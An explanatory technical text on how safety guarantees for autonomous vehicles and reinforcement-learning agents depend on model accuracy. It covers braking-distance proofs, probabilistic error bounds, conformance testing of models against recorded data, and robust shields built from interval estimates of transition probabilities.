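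The proof can also fail when the rear vehicle brakes harder than the one in front. Hasuo's proof assumes that b₁ is smaller than b₂, an assumption he calls crucial. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when it is false. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, with 8 m/s² of braking, is 2 m behind a van travelling at 15 m/s, with only 4 m/s². Both brake at the same moment. The car needs 25 m to stop and the van 28.1 m, so the formula accepts any positive gap. But the car would gain 3.1 m on the van in the 1.25 seconds before their speeds match, so it hits the van. The formula misses this collision because it compares only the final resting positions. Koopman and colleagues add a term for collisions that happen before the vehicles stop.

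They also calculated how much the required gap depends on the braking assumptions. At 25 m/s with a half-second response, a car that can count on at least 0.6 g of braking (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²), behind one that brakes at 1 g at most, needs 40.5 m. If its braking may be as weak as 0.05 g, as on ice, and the front car's braking has no upper limit, it needs 727 m, which no one would tolerate on a dry summer road. Choosing a milder "worst" value that conditions are merely unlikely to exceed "simply buries the problem", in their words. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own bounds and proof. This recovers most of the lost freedom, but the car must then identify which region it is in, which it cannot do with certainty.

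### Small errors in probabilities

A hard guarantee says nothing once reality leaves the model. A probabilistic guarantee weakens by an amount that can be calculated, provided that someone can bound the error. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose that, in every state the policy may visit, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. Then the probability of failure within T steps, p in reality and p̂ in the model, satisfies:

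|p − p̂| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

The argument tracks the overlap between the two distributions. They share at least 1 − ε of their probability at each step, and so at least (1 − ε)ᵀ after T steps. The probability of any outcome can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this overlap to improve a classic result on how model error affects expected reward. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound for safety properties over a fixed number of steps.

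With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1, so if the model predicts a 1% chance of failure, the bound allows a true chance as high as 11%. At 1,000 steps Tε reaches 1 and no longer limits the failure probability, while the sharper expression gives 0.63. To keep the error below one percentage point over 1,000 steps, an engineer would need ε of about 0.00001.

Errors of this size can compound. If the model puts the risk of failure at 0.0001 per step and the true risk is 0.001, the two differ on fewer than one step in a thousand. Over 1,000 independent steps, however, the model predicts failure with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, while the true probability is 63%. A tighter analysis can't remove the problem, because the bound is exact when the model assigns no risk and the true risk is ε at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026)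 therefore tries to improve how simulators learn. For runs with no fixed end, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) replaces T with the expected number of relevant state changes before the outcome is settled, so tasks that tend to finish quickly accumulate less error.

Such a bound is meaningful only if the limit ε holds in every relevant state, including rare ones, which a low average error doesn't ensure. It also depends on how closeness is defined. Total variation ignores distance, so if the model puts the car at exactly 28 m and the car is really at 28.001 m, the total variation is 1, the largest possible. Bian and Abate avoid this problem by letting a state in one model correspond to a similar state in the other, under strict conditions. They warn that a looser definition found in the literature lets the error in a failure probability approach 1 within two steps,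 however small ε is.

Engineers seldom know the true probabilities. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield loses its guarantee if it treats estimated probabilities as exact. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a shield allowing for a range of probabilities may be more conservative.

### Which errors a wider model can absorb

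Wrong parameters are relatively easy to handle because braking force, vehicle mass and road slope each have a plausible range, and the engineer can plan for the worst value in it.

A missing state variable is harder to handle because its effect depends on what the variable does. The car's state, for example, omits brake temperature. If hot brakes decelerate the car at 6 m/s² and cold ones at 8, the range from 5 to 9 covers both, and the filter merely brakes earlier than necessary when the brakes are cold. Now suppose the brakes take half a second to respond. During that half second the deceleration is zero, which is outside the range, and the car travels another 10 m. Widening the range to include zero would make the filter useless, because the model would then allow brakes that never work. The engineer has to add the delay to the model, after which the filter takes over at 50 m. *Adaptive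 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) instead uses a shield that infers the hidden quantity while the system runs. The shield reduced violations in simulated tasks, but its theory bounds an average cost rate, which is weaker than a guarantee for any single run.

Perception errors also may or may not have a known bound. If the speed reading may be off by 1 m/s and the distance reading by 1 m, the filter can add 1 m/s to the measured speed and subtract 1 m from the measured distance. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, it then takes over when the measured distance is 45.1 m. If a camera misses the obstacle altogether, the error has no such bound. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large AI models in robots, warns that filters retrofitted to these models are only as reliable as the state estimate they receive, and that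 the estimate may fail under the same unfamiliar conditions that cause the model to make mistakes.

A set wide enough to contain everything other road users might do is usually too wide to allow driving. Hasuo describes a car boxed in on all sides. If the surrounding cars close in, it can do nothing to avoid a collision, so no safety proof is possible without assumptions about their drivers. RSS assumes that others respect certain duties, such as not cutting in recklessly, and its following rule also excludes freak events such as a comet that instantly stops the car in front. Assuming that the car in front can brake harder would cover more cases, but *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objects that planning for a race car with 4 g of braking would make automated vehicles far too cautious. In the example above, it would nearly double the gap, from 17.8 m to 34.9 m. Hsu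 and colleagues recall prototype cars that failed to find a safe merge onto a busy motorway and took the off-ramp instead. Filters that adjust their assumptions to observed behaviour avoid some of this excess caution, but according to Hsu and colleagues they usually lose the guarantee for all time unless they make further assumptions about people.

So some assumption about other people has to stay, and the reader of a guarantee needs to know what happens when they break it. Hasuo's answer is partly legal, because the rules help identify who was at fault. That may matter a great deal to a manufacturer, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be no collisions.

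Unmodelled hazards arise when nobody thought to include the relevant quantity in the model. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder that falls onto the road and a spilled cargo of slime eels. A wider range of braking values may happen to cover the eels, because they reduce friction, but it does not cover a hole in the road, because the filter checks only the distance to the obstacle. CBS News reported that in June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after some of them had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software reportedly could not recognise such zones. The recall did not involve a failed proof, but it illustrates the difficulty, since a car could enter a closed lane without violating a correct theorem about stopping before obstacles.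 The case is also a perception error, and real failures will often fit more than one category.

Widening the model does not help when the specification omits a harm, because it adds possible behaviours without adding forbidden outcomes. The braking car's failure set contains only collisions with the obstacle ahead. If the filter brakes hard and a lorry hits the car from behind, or if the car stops on a level crossing, the guarantee still holds. A wider model may even make the omitted harm more common, because it makes the filter more conservative, so it brakes more often.

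### A predictive shield and its gridworlds

Papers often report a hard guarantee alongside robustness to distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) does so for an agent on a small grid. Dyna-Q stores a value for each action in each cell, and also builds a model of the environment that it can use to simulate moves. An ordinary shield replaces an unsafe action with a fixed one, such as stopping, which may leave the agent stuck. The new shield checks the agent's plan N steps ahead. If the plan is unsafe within those steps, the algorithm simulates the next few moves with the shield on, updates a temporary copy of the values and uses it to pick an action. A final check replaces that action if it is still unsafe.

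Under the theorem, an agent that starts in a suitable state never violates the safety constraints. The proof takes one sentence, because only verified actions pass the final check. The lookahead contributes nothing to safety. The guarantee depends on the assumptions that a working safety controller is given and that the safety model contains a transition if and only if the real environment does. The second assumption is stronger than necessary, since a conformant model would be enough.

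The evidence for robustness comes from experiments in two gridworlds of about 36 and 49 cells. In the first, the researchers trained the agent with a clear path and then placed new obstacles across it. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With the ordinary shield, it stopped in front of them and stayed there. With the new shield and a horizon of zero, it went round in a loop. With a horizon of one, it reached the goal, and its routes, averaged over several starting cells, were about 6% longer than the shortest possible. In the second world, a gate that had been open in training stayed shut until the third step. The agent with the new shield reached the goal four steps sooner than an agent retrained in the changed world, but the agent with the ordinary shield did slightly better still on average, because waiting at the gate was the best plan.

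In both tests the shield received the current positions of the obstacles. The shift therefore made the agent's learned values out of date but did not affect the premise of the theorem. The experiments show that the agent can still complete its task after the map changes. A test of the safety claim would need a change that makes the safety model inaccurate, such as a slippery cell from which a single move carries the agent two cells. If the model lacks that transition, the shield may approve a move that ends in an obstacle, and the theorem doesn't apply. Jin and colleagues give the gap between simulation and reality as an example of the shifts their method withstands, but this claim goes beyond what they tested.

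They are more careful about moving obstacles, where they say a hard guarantee would need a prediction that includes too many possible positions rather than too few. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Those 25 cells are more than half of the grid, and a few steps later the prediction is close to the agnostic model.

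## Testing whether a model covers the real system

The crude model of the braking car allows any deceleration from 5 to 9 m/s², and the filter's guarantee holds only if the real car's deceleration stays within that range at every stop. An engineer has to derive such a range from measurements of the real car and then decide what past stops imply about the next one.

*Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) divides this work into three tasks. In conformance checking, an engineer compares a given model with given recordings. In conformance testing, the engineer also chooses which recordings to make and when to stop. In identification, the engineer searches a family of models for one that covers the recordings but is still narrow enough to be useful. Checking is straightforward, since a computer can go through the recordings one at a time. Testing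 is harder, partly because there is usually no clear definition of how many recordings are enough for a safety argument.

### Enlarging a model until it fits

The procedure starts with a nominal model, which gives one prediction for each starting state and sequence of actions. The engineer derives it from physics or fits it to data, and it may be fairly inaccurate. The engineer then runs the real system on a set of test cases, each of which combines a known starting state with planned actions, and records the system's outputs, the quantities that the sensors measure.

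The engineer then adds uncertainty wherever the model may be wrong, for example in the starting state, the actions as the machine carries them out, outside forces or sensor readings. Each uncertain quantity gets a range around its nominal value, so the model now gives a set of possible outputs for each moment, called the reachable set. The engineer enlarges the ranges until every recorded output lies inside the reachable set for that moment.

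Suppose the nominal deceleration is 8 m/s², and five test stops give 7.1, 7.6, 7.9, 8.2 and 8.4 m/s². The largest deviation is 0.9, so the smallest range centred on 8 that covers the data is 7.1 to 8.9 m/s². At 20 m/s, a filter designed for 7.1 m/s² takes over at 20²/(2 × 7.1) = 28.2 m. A sixth stop at 7.3 m/s² would leave the range unchanged, but one at 6.5 would contradict the model, and the engineer would have to widen the range to 6.5 to 9.5 m/s² and move the takeover point to 30.8 m.

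If the ranges can grow without limit, covering the recordings is weak evidence for the model, because a wide enough range of sensor noise covers any recorded output, whatever caused the error. The procedure fails only if the engineer has left out the kind of uncertainty needed to explain the recordings. For example, if a pendulum model computes each angle exactly from the previous angle and speed, no uncertainty about the torque can account for measured angles and speeds that break this rule. It is more informative to check how wide the ranges had to become and whether the model also covers recordings that were not used in the fit.

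### Three kinds of conformance

A model can cover a system in a weaker or a stronger sense. Write T for the real (target) system and M for the model. For a given test case, let Yₖ be the set of outputs a system can produce at time step k, O the set of whole output sequences it can produce, and Z the set of whole sequences of states and outputs together. Researchers use three definitions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

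| Relation | Requirement for every test case | What carries over from model to system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Yₖ(T) ⊆ Yₖ(M) at every step k | claims that some output never occurs, such as a distance below zero |
| Trace conformance | O(T) ⊆ O(M) | also claims about order in time, such as that a stopped car stays stopped |
| Simulation conformance | Z(T) ⊆ Z(M) | also claims about internal states, such as a limit on brake temperature |

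(The word "simulation" is a technical term here and does not refer to running a simulator.)

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates the difference with a pendulum whose angle is the only measured output. In the model, the pendulum hangs at rest, and the only uncertainty is a jolt at the start that shifts the angle by either a or −a. The model's equations make the next two readings equal, so the reachable set is {−a, a} at both readings, but the only possible sequences are (a, a) and (−a, −a).

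Suppose the real pendulum gives the readings a and then −a. Each reading lies in its reachable set, so the recording is consistent with reachset conformance. But the model cannot produce the two readings in sequence, because the jolt would have to go both ways, so the recording rules out trace conformance. Simulation conformance is stricter still, because a single choice of disturbances must reproduce both the angles and the pendulum's speeds, which the engineer must also measure.

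The weakest relation, reachset conformance, is enough to show that a car stays out of its failure set if that set depends only on measured outputs. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe it as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. Rausch and Oehlerking recommend it for such properties because the stricter relations make a conformant model harder to find. The three relations coincide for deterministic systems with a single starting state, so the choice matters only when the model or system can behave in more than one way in the same test case.

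Test cases use planned actions, whereas a safety filter chooses its actions in response to what the car does. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing each part of a system with a reachset-conformant model produces a combined model that is also reachset-conformant, even when outputs feed back into later actions, as they do with a safety filter. The theorem requires each part's model to be fully conformant for every test case.

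### Finding the smallest ranges

If only one quantity is uncertain, as in the example of the five stops, the engineer just has to find the largest deviation. If several are uncertain, many combinations of ranges cover the same data, because the same error can have different sources. For example, an error in the pendulum's angle might come from the torque, an outside disturbance or the sensor. ConfID, a method by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, finds the combination that gives the smallest reachable sets.

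The unknown is a list α of half-widths, one for each uncertain quantity. For the pendulum there are five, covering the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, the outside disturbance and the sensor noise. ConfID solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear:

minimise γα

subject to, for every recorded run: |β| ≤ α and Δ = Gβ

Here Δ is the gap between the recorded outputs and the nominal prediction. The list β contains one deviation for each uncertain quantity at each moment, and G converts them into changes in the output. The constraints therefore require that, for every run, some deviations within the permitted ranges reproduce the recording. Each entry of γ measures how much the reachable sets grow when the corresponding range widens.

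The three relations differ only in their constraints. For reachset conformance, the computer may choose a new β at each time step. Trace conformance requires one β for the whole run. For simulation conformance, the computer starts each step at the measured state and must reach the next measured state and output.

Most real systems are nonlinear, so the matrix G is only an approximation. ConfID therefore adds a margin for the approximation error to the model. In tests on a simulated quadrotor drone, the margin made the reachable sets 7% to 30% larger. As the researchers increased the disturbances, the share of new runs that satisfied simulation conformance stayed at about 96% with the margin but fell from about 90% to 70% without it. Lützow and Althoff note that if the conformance check relied on overestimated reachable sets, a safety proof that uses the model must overestimate them at least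 as much.

### Why finite data cannot prove conformance

All three definitions refer to every test case and everything the real system might do, but an engineer has only a finite number of recordings. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that nobody can certify the exact relations from finite data. A single run outside the model refutes conformance, but Rausch and Oehlerking note that runs inside it only increase confidence and don't amount to a formal proof. For example, a car could match every stop an engineer has recorded and still brake at only 4 m/s² in the next one.

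Systems with discrete states are an exception. An engineer who can bound the number of states can use existing methods to construct a set of tests that proves conformance. This is realistic for the small gridworlds in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but not for a car, because its speed and distance vary continuously.

For most physical systems, then, claiming that the model covers everything requires an extra assumption. ConfID makes the statistical assumption that recorded and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution, which lets it bound how often a future run will fall outside the model.

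### Two bounds on coverage

Let η be the coverage, meaning the probability that the fitted model covers a new run. Let n be the number of recorded runs and d the number of half-widths in α. (In this section d no longer stands for the distance to the obstacle.) Apart from some technical conditions on the linear program, the bounds need only the assumption about how the runs arise:

E[η] ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1)

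P(η ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

The car with one uncertain quantity shows where the first bound comes from. After five recorded stops, a sixth falls outside the range only if its deviation is the largest of the six. All six stops come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the largest deviation. The sixth therefore falls outside with probability 1/6, and expected coverage is 5/6, or 1 − 1/(5 + 1). With d half-widths, at most d of the runs determine the solution, and the engineer could delete the others without changing it. A new run falls outside the model only if it would help determine the solution if it were added to the n recorded runs, and the chance of that is at most d/(n + 1).

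The first bound is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, but a particular engineer may have been unlucky and recorded only mild stops. The second bound addresses this. The engineer picks a tolerable miss rate ε, and the right-hand side gives the confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than ε. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, and the sum is the probability of fewer than d misses in n tries when each try misses with probability ε.

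With 99 recorded stops and one half-width, expected coverage is 99%. The confidence that coverage is at least 95% is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or 99.4%, but the confidence that it is at least 99% is only 63%. A reader therefore needs to know whether a reported "99% coverage" is an expected value or a lower bound that holds with a stated confidence.

For the pendulum, d = 5. With 500 recorded runs, expected coverage is at least 1 − 5/501, or 99%. Setting ε = 0.05 in the second bound gives coverage of at least 0.95 with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. An engineer needs about 1,160 runs to raise the coverage to 0.98 at the same confidence. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a miss rate of one in a million would take more than 23 million runs.

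### From a hard guarantee to a probabilistic one

The filter's proof still shows that the car avoids the obstacle as long as it behaves in a way the model allows. But the engineer now knows only that the model covers the next stop with probability η, so the hard guarantee becomes probabilistic. The chance of a collision in any one stop is at most 1 − η, and it may be lower because a stop outside the model can still end safely. With the second bound, the engineer can claim, with a stated confidence, that the collision probability is at most ε. Both the data the engineer collected and the stop itself are random.

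The guarantee applies to one run of the length tested, and risk accumulates over runs as it does over steps. With coverage of 0.98, the chance that the model covers all of 100 independent stops is only 13%. If the model was fitted only to the first second of braking, the guarantee does not extend to the rest of a 2.5-second stop. If the sensors are noisy, the guarantee applies to the measured values, so a speedometer that always reads too low could go unnoticed.

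### Results on simulated systems and an industrial robot

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor and recordings from a KUKA KR300, a six-jointed industrial robot. They deliberately made the nominal models of the simulated systems wrong. The true pendulum was 5% longer than its model, and the true quadrotor was 5% heavier. Every run lasted half a second.

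They first checked the bounds on the pendulum, using 2,400 separately drawn data sets of 50 to 200 runs each. Average coverage was above the first bound in every setting. Coverage fell below the second bound, set at 99% confidence, for 5 of the data sets, while that confidence level allows about 24. The bounds are somewhat pessimistic here because the formula allows for five runs to determine the solution, but for reachset and trace conformance fewer than three did on average.

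For the main comparison, they fitted each model to 200 runs, tested it on 100 new ones and repeated this 50 times. One baseline, the residual box, takes the nominal prediction and puts a box around it that is large enough for the prediction errors in the data. These are the results for trace conformance, with standard deviations over the repetitions:

| System | Half-widths fitted by ConfID (d) | Guaranteed expected coverage | ConfID | Residual box |
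|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Quadrotor | 16 | 0.92 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.09 |
| KUKA robot | 7 | 0.97 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |

The averages are close, but ConfID's coverage varied less, and the residual box's sets were about 30% larger than ConfID's on the quadrotor and about 10% larger on the robot. The researchers also tried a version of ConfID that holds back some runs to calibrate the size of the ranges, an idea from conformal prediction. Its sets were about as large as ConfID's, but its coverage was less dependable. When the researchers fitted reachset-conformant models of the quadrotor, ConfID covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions. The calibrated version fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions and the residual box in up to 16.

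The three relations also gave very different results in the experiments. The reachset-conformant pendulum model covered 99% of new runs when the researchers checked each moment separately, but it could not reproduce any of them as a whole sequence. The simulation-conformant quadrotor model met all three definitions in at least 98% of new runs, but its sets were 67% larger than those of the reachset-conformant model. An engineer who only needs to prove that a drone stays away from a wall would have to work with these larger sets to get properties that the proof does not use.

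The robot results are the most relevant to practice, since nobody knows the true equations of a real robot, but they have limits. For the simulation-conformant robot model, the margin for the approximation error grew without bound over several steps because friction changes so abruptly near zero speed. The researchers also smoothed the recordings, so the guarantees hold for the smoothed signals. They drew the runs for fitting and the runs for testing at random from the same 34 recorded trajectories, as the theorem requires. The 98% therefore applies to further excerpts from those trajectories and is not evidence about a robot that carries a heavier tool or performs a new task.

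### When the tests differ from use

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff list as a limitation that their method's guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. Suppose an engineer records stops only on dry roads, and the model covers 99% of dry stops. If one stop in ten later takes place on a wet road, overall coverage could be as low as 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, because the data contain no information about wet stops. In general, if the distribution of runs in use differs from that of the test runs by δ in total variation, coverage falls by at most δ. To use this bound, the engineer needs a value for δ, which the test data alone cannot provide.

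The assumption also conflicts with good testing practice. Rausch and Oehlerking want tests that challenge the model, because those are the most likely to expose an error. But if an engineer picks difficult tests, the bounds describe coverage on difficult tests and not in ordinary use. It makes sense to use hard tests to look for contradictions and a separate random sample of ordinary runs to calculate the coverage figure.

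Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. An engineer might fit a model to recordings of a cautious early policy that brakes gently and from far away. If the agent later learns to brake hard at the last moment, its runs no longer come from the distribution the engineer sampled.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, fitted conformant models to a real robot arm and used them to design its controller. An optimiser chose the controller's settings, called gains, using the fitted model, so no agent learned by trial and error. The aim was to guarantee limits on how far the arm could stray from its planned path, without exceeding what its motors can deliver. The guarantee holds for the model, which is reachset-conformant with respect to the recorded test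 data.

Those data came from 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movement under a controller that Liu and colleagues had tuned by hand. They treated every sample, taken every 4 milliseconds, as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 test cases for each of the arm's six joints. Neighbouring test cases overlap almost completely and are therefore far from independent, so it would be wrong to use this figure as n in the coverage bounds. Liu and colleagues do not claim a coverage probability.

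They fitted six models of increasing detail. The simplest described only the arm's mechanics, while the most detailed also included the software that estimates joint speed and the communication delay between the arm and its computer. After fitting, all six covered every test case, but they needed different amounts of uncertainty to do so. For the first joint, the measure of reachable-set size was about 15 times as large for the simplest model as for the most detailed one.

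The optimiser then chose gains for each model, and the gains were too high for the models that left out the delay. On the first joint, the natural frequency (a measure of how aggressively the controller corrects errors) was 100 with the simplest model, compared with 19 with the most detailed model and 20 in the hand-tuned controller. The real arm became unstable. When the researchers added the new recordings, the uncertainty grew so much that the optimiser could no longer find an acceptable controller for the models without the delay.

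Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Reachset conformance does not carry stability over from the model to the robot, and the original recordings did not excite the dynamics that mattered. To address this, they fit a model, design a controller, run the robot with it and check whether the new recordings still fit the model. If not, they add them to the data and start again. Only the two models that included the delay led to a controller that passed this check, and the most detailed model passed after the first round. The new recordings came from a validation trajectory, so the final guarantee is relative to the original data and that trajectory.

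The loop is a sensible response, but engineers using it discover that a model is bad by letting the robot misbehave. The researchers warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the hardware and the operator. Engineers working with a learning agent face the same problem, because they need recordings of a new policy to check whether the model covers it, but they cannot safely make those recordings without a model that already does.

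The study by Lützow, Urbano and colleagues suggests a partial solution. They recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h on a test bench for a car's front brake, at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded discs. A model fitted to six of these also covered the other two. This is encouraging, but with six runs and six half-widths the first bound guarantees an expected coverage of only 1/7, and the researchers say that a useful guarantee would take considerably more tests. The bench also leaves out the tyres and the road.

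They then doubled a gain in the software that controls the brake pressure and recorded one more application. Pressure built up faster, and the old model no longer covered it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the ranges to include the new run. For changes without new recordings, they propose widening the ranges by engineering judgement and repeating the safety analysis with the larger reachable sets. This provides no statistical guarantee until enough new measurements are available. An engineer could treat a new policy the same way, starting with wider ranges and narrowing them only as recordings of the agent's driving accumulate.

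## Learning the model from data with error bounds

An engineer without equations of motion can sample the system by putting it in a state, taking an action and recording what happens. With enough samples, the engineer can estimate the dynamics and bound the estimate's error. The estimate and the bound together form a conformant model, as long as the bound holds. The procedure is easiest to follow when the system has finitely many states, because the unknown dynamics are then a list of probabilities.

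### An interval for every probability

Suppose an engineer tries action u in state s n times, and state s′ follows k times. The estimated probability of s′ is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, puts the true probability within this distance of the estimate, with confidence 1 − δ:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For δ = 0.001, the distance is 0.062 after 1,000 samples and 0.0062 after 100,000. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 3.8 million samples. Under the bound Tε, a run of 1,000 steps requires an error of about 0.00001 per step, which would take 38 billion samples.

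Hoeffding's inequality works for any probability, but its bounds are loose for rare events, which matter most for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are based on the exact binomial distribution. If the car takes an action 1,000 times and never skids, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of a skid is 0.0076, compared with 0.062 from Hoeffding's inequality for the same δ. About 7,600 trials without a skid would lower the Clopper-Pearson bound to 0.001.

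The guarantee requires every interval in the model to be right, so the permitted chance of error has to be divided among them. If an engineer rounds the car's distance to whole metres up to 100 and its speed to whole metres per second up to 20, there are 101 × 21 = 2,121 states and, with three actions, 6,363 pairs of state and action. Treating all speeds that round to 20 m/s as one state is a further approximation, which the intervals don't cover. If each pair can lead to five next states, the model has 31,815 probabilities. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05/31,815, or about 1.6 in a million.

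Sharing δ among the pairs increases Hoeffding's distance only slightly, from 0.062 to 0.084 after 1,000 samples, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The number of pairs has a much larger effect on the total number of samples, since each pair needs its own. To get within 0.001 everywhere, the engineer would need about 7 million samples for each pair and 45 billion in total.

### Guarding against the worst model

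A robust Markov decision process uses sets of possible transition probabilities instead of exact values. It is also called an interval Markov decision process when intervals define the sets. The safety calculation treats it as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an imaginary adversary then chooses the worst probabilities in the set.

Suppose that braking in some state leads to a safe stop with estimated probability 0.97, a skid with 0.02 and a collision with 0.01, and that one skid in five ends in a collision. The estimated collision risk is 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.014. Let each probability's interval extend 0.01 on either side of its estimate. The adversary raises the probability of an immediate collision to 0.02. It can't also raise the probability of a skid to 0.03, because a safe stop has probability at least 0.96 and the three must sum to 1. The worst-case risk is therefore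 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.024.

To extend this to whole runs, let F(s) be an upper bound on the probability of failure from state s when the agent does its best to stay safe. Let 𝒫(s, u) be the set of possible probabilities for action u in state s. *Robust Shielding* requires:

F(s) = 1, for every s in the failure set

F(s) ≥ min over u of ( max over P in 𝒫(s, u) of E[F(s′)] ), for every other s

The right-hand side of the second line is the robust Bellman operator. It resembles the equation for the safety value V, with a probability of failure in place of a distance. A computer finds F by applying the operator repeatedly.

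A shield that checked only F at each step would still let the agent repeat a risky action until it broke the requirement. *Robust Shielding* prevents this with a violation budget, which starts at p, the permitted probability of failure. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. Each new budget must be at least F, and their average, under the worst probabilities in the set, must not exceed the current budget.

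Suppose p is 0.1 and a risky action fails with probability at most 0.06. A failure state has F = 1, so it needs a budget of 1. If v is the budget after a success, the rule requires 0.06 × 1 + 0.94v ≤ 0.1, so v can be at most 0.043. A second risky action would need a budget of at least 0.06, so the shield blocks it.

The same accounting also proves safety. The average budget never rises above p, and every run that fails ends with a budget of 1, so at most a fraction p of runs can fail. Every policy that obeys the shield therefore meets the requirement, whichever probabilities in the set are the true ones, a property the paper calls soundness. This means the agent can learn any policy the shield allows. If the intervals have 95% confidence, then the probability of failure is at most p with 95% confidence.

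The shield is also optimal for the robust model, meaning that it excludes no policy that is safe for every member of the set. This holds exactly when F is as small as the operator allows and approximately otherwise, provided that the shield's simplified view of the state omits nothing that affects which policies are safe. The shield can still exclude policies that are safe in the real system, but the resulting loss shrinks as the intervals narrow. The formula for this loss includes the expected time until a run's outcome is settled, and the paper's general upper bound on that time grows exponentially with the number of states. For all but small models, the performance bound may therefore be too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. The safety guarantee holds for any amount of data that yields a shield.

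### Transitions that never occurred in the data

No amount of sampling can show that a transition is impossible. Even if a million trials from a state never lead straight into an obstacle, the confidence interval for that transition still includes a small positive probability. A worst-case analysis that can assume this probability at every step makes a long run look dangerous whatever the agent does.

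An engineer can rule out unobserved transitions in two ways. One is to use prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, such as the fact that a car can't jump 50 m in a tenth of a second. The other is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01 and an action leads to the same state in about 760 consecutive trials, the model can leave out other outcomes, because any possible one would very probably have appeared. With a minimum of one in a million, the same conclusion takes 7.6 million trials. The data can't confirm the minimum itself. A patch of ice that the car meets once in ten million stops would violate it, and the guarantee would fail even though nothing in the samples would show it.

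### Shields built from point estimates

A simpler shield treats the estimated probabilities as exact. An action that causes a crash 5% of the time has a 60% chance of causing none in ten trials, which would make its estimated risk zero. The agent then has no reason to avoid the action and will use it often if it earns a high reward.

*Robust Shielding* compares the two approaches on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and the game Pacman. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator, and built the robust shields from intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. With small and moderate samples, the shield built from point estimates frequently fell below the required probability of safety, often while earning a high reward. The robust shields met the requirement, except in one version of Pacman, where the intervals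 from the smallest samples were too wide for any robust shield to meet it. The robust shields earned less with little data, and approached the reward of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples grew.

These results support the argument for intervals, but they are a weak test of the guarantee. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, and that is too few episodes to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one.

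### A shield that changes during learning

The shield in those experiments exists before the agent starts to learn, because the simulator can supply samples from any state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that always starts in the same state and may have a real accident whenever it collects data. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm counts transitions as the agent learns and, by default, recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

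The shield normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of safety is within 0.01 of the best. Before the first update, almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly uses this fallback rule. But if every action looks almost certain to fail, all of them are within 0.01 of the best and the rule blocks none. The shield may therefore give little protection in the first 1,000 episodes, when the agent has learned least. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations during training may be unavoidable, and aim to keep the number low.

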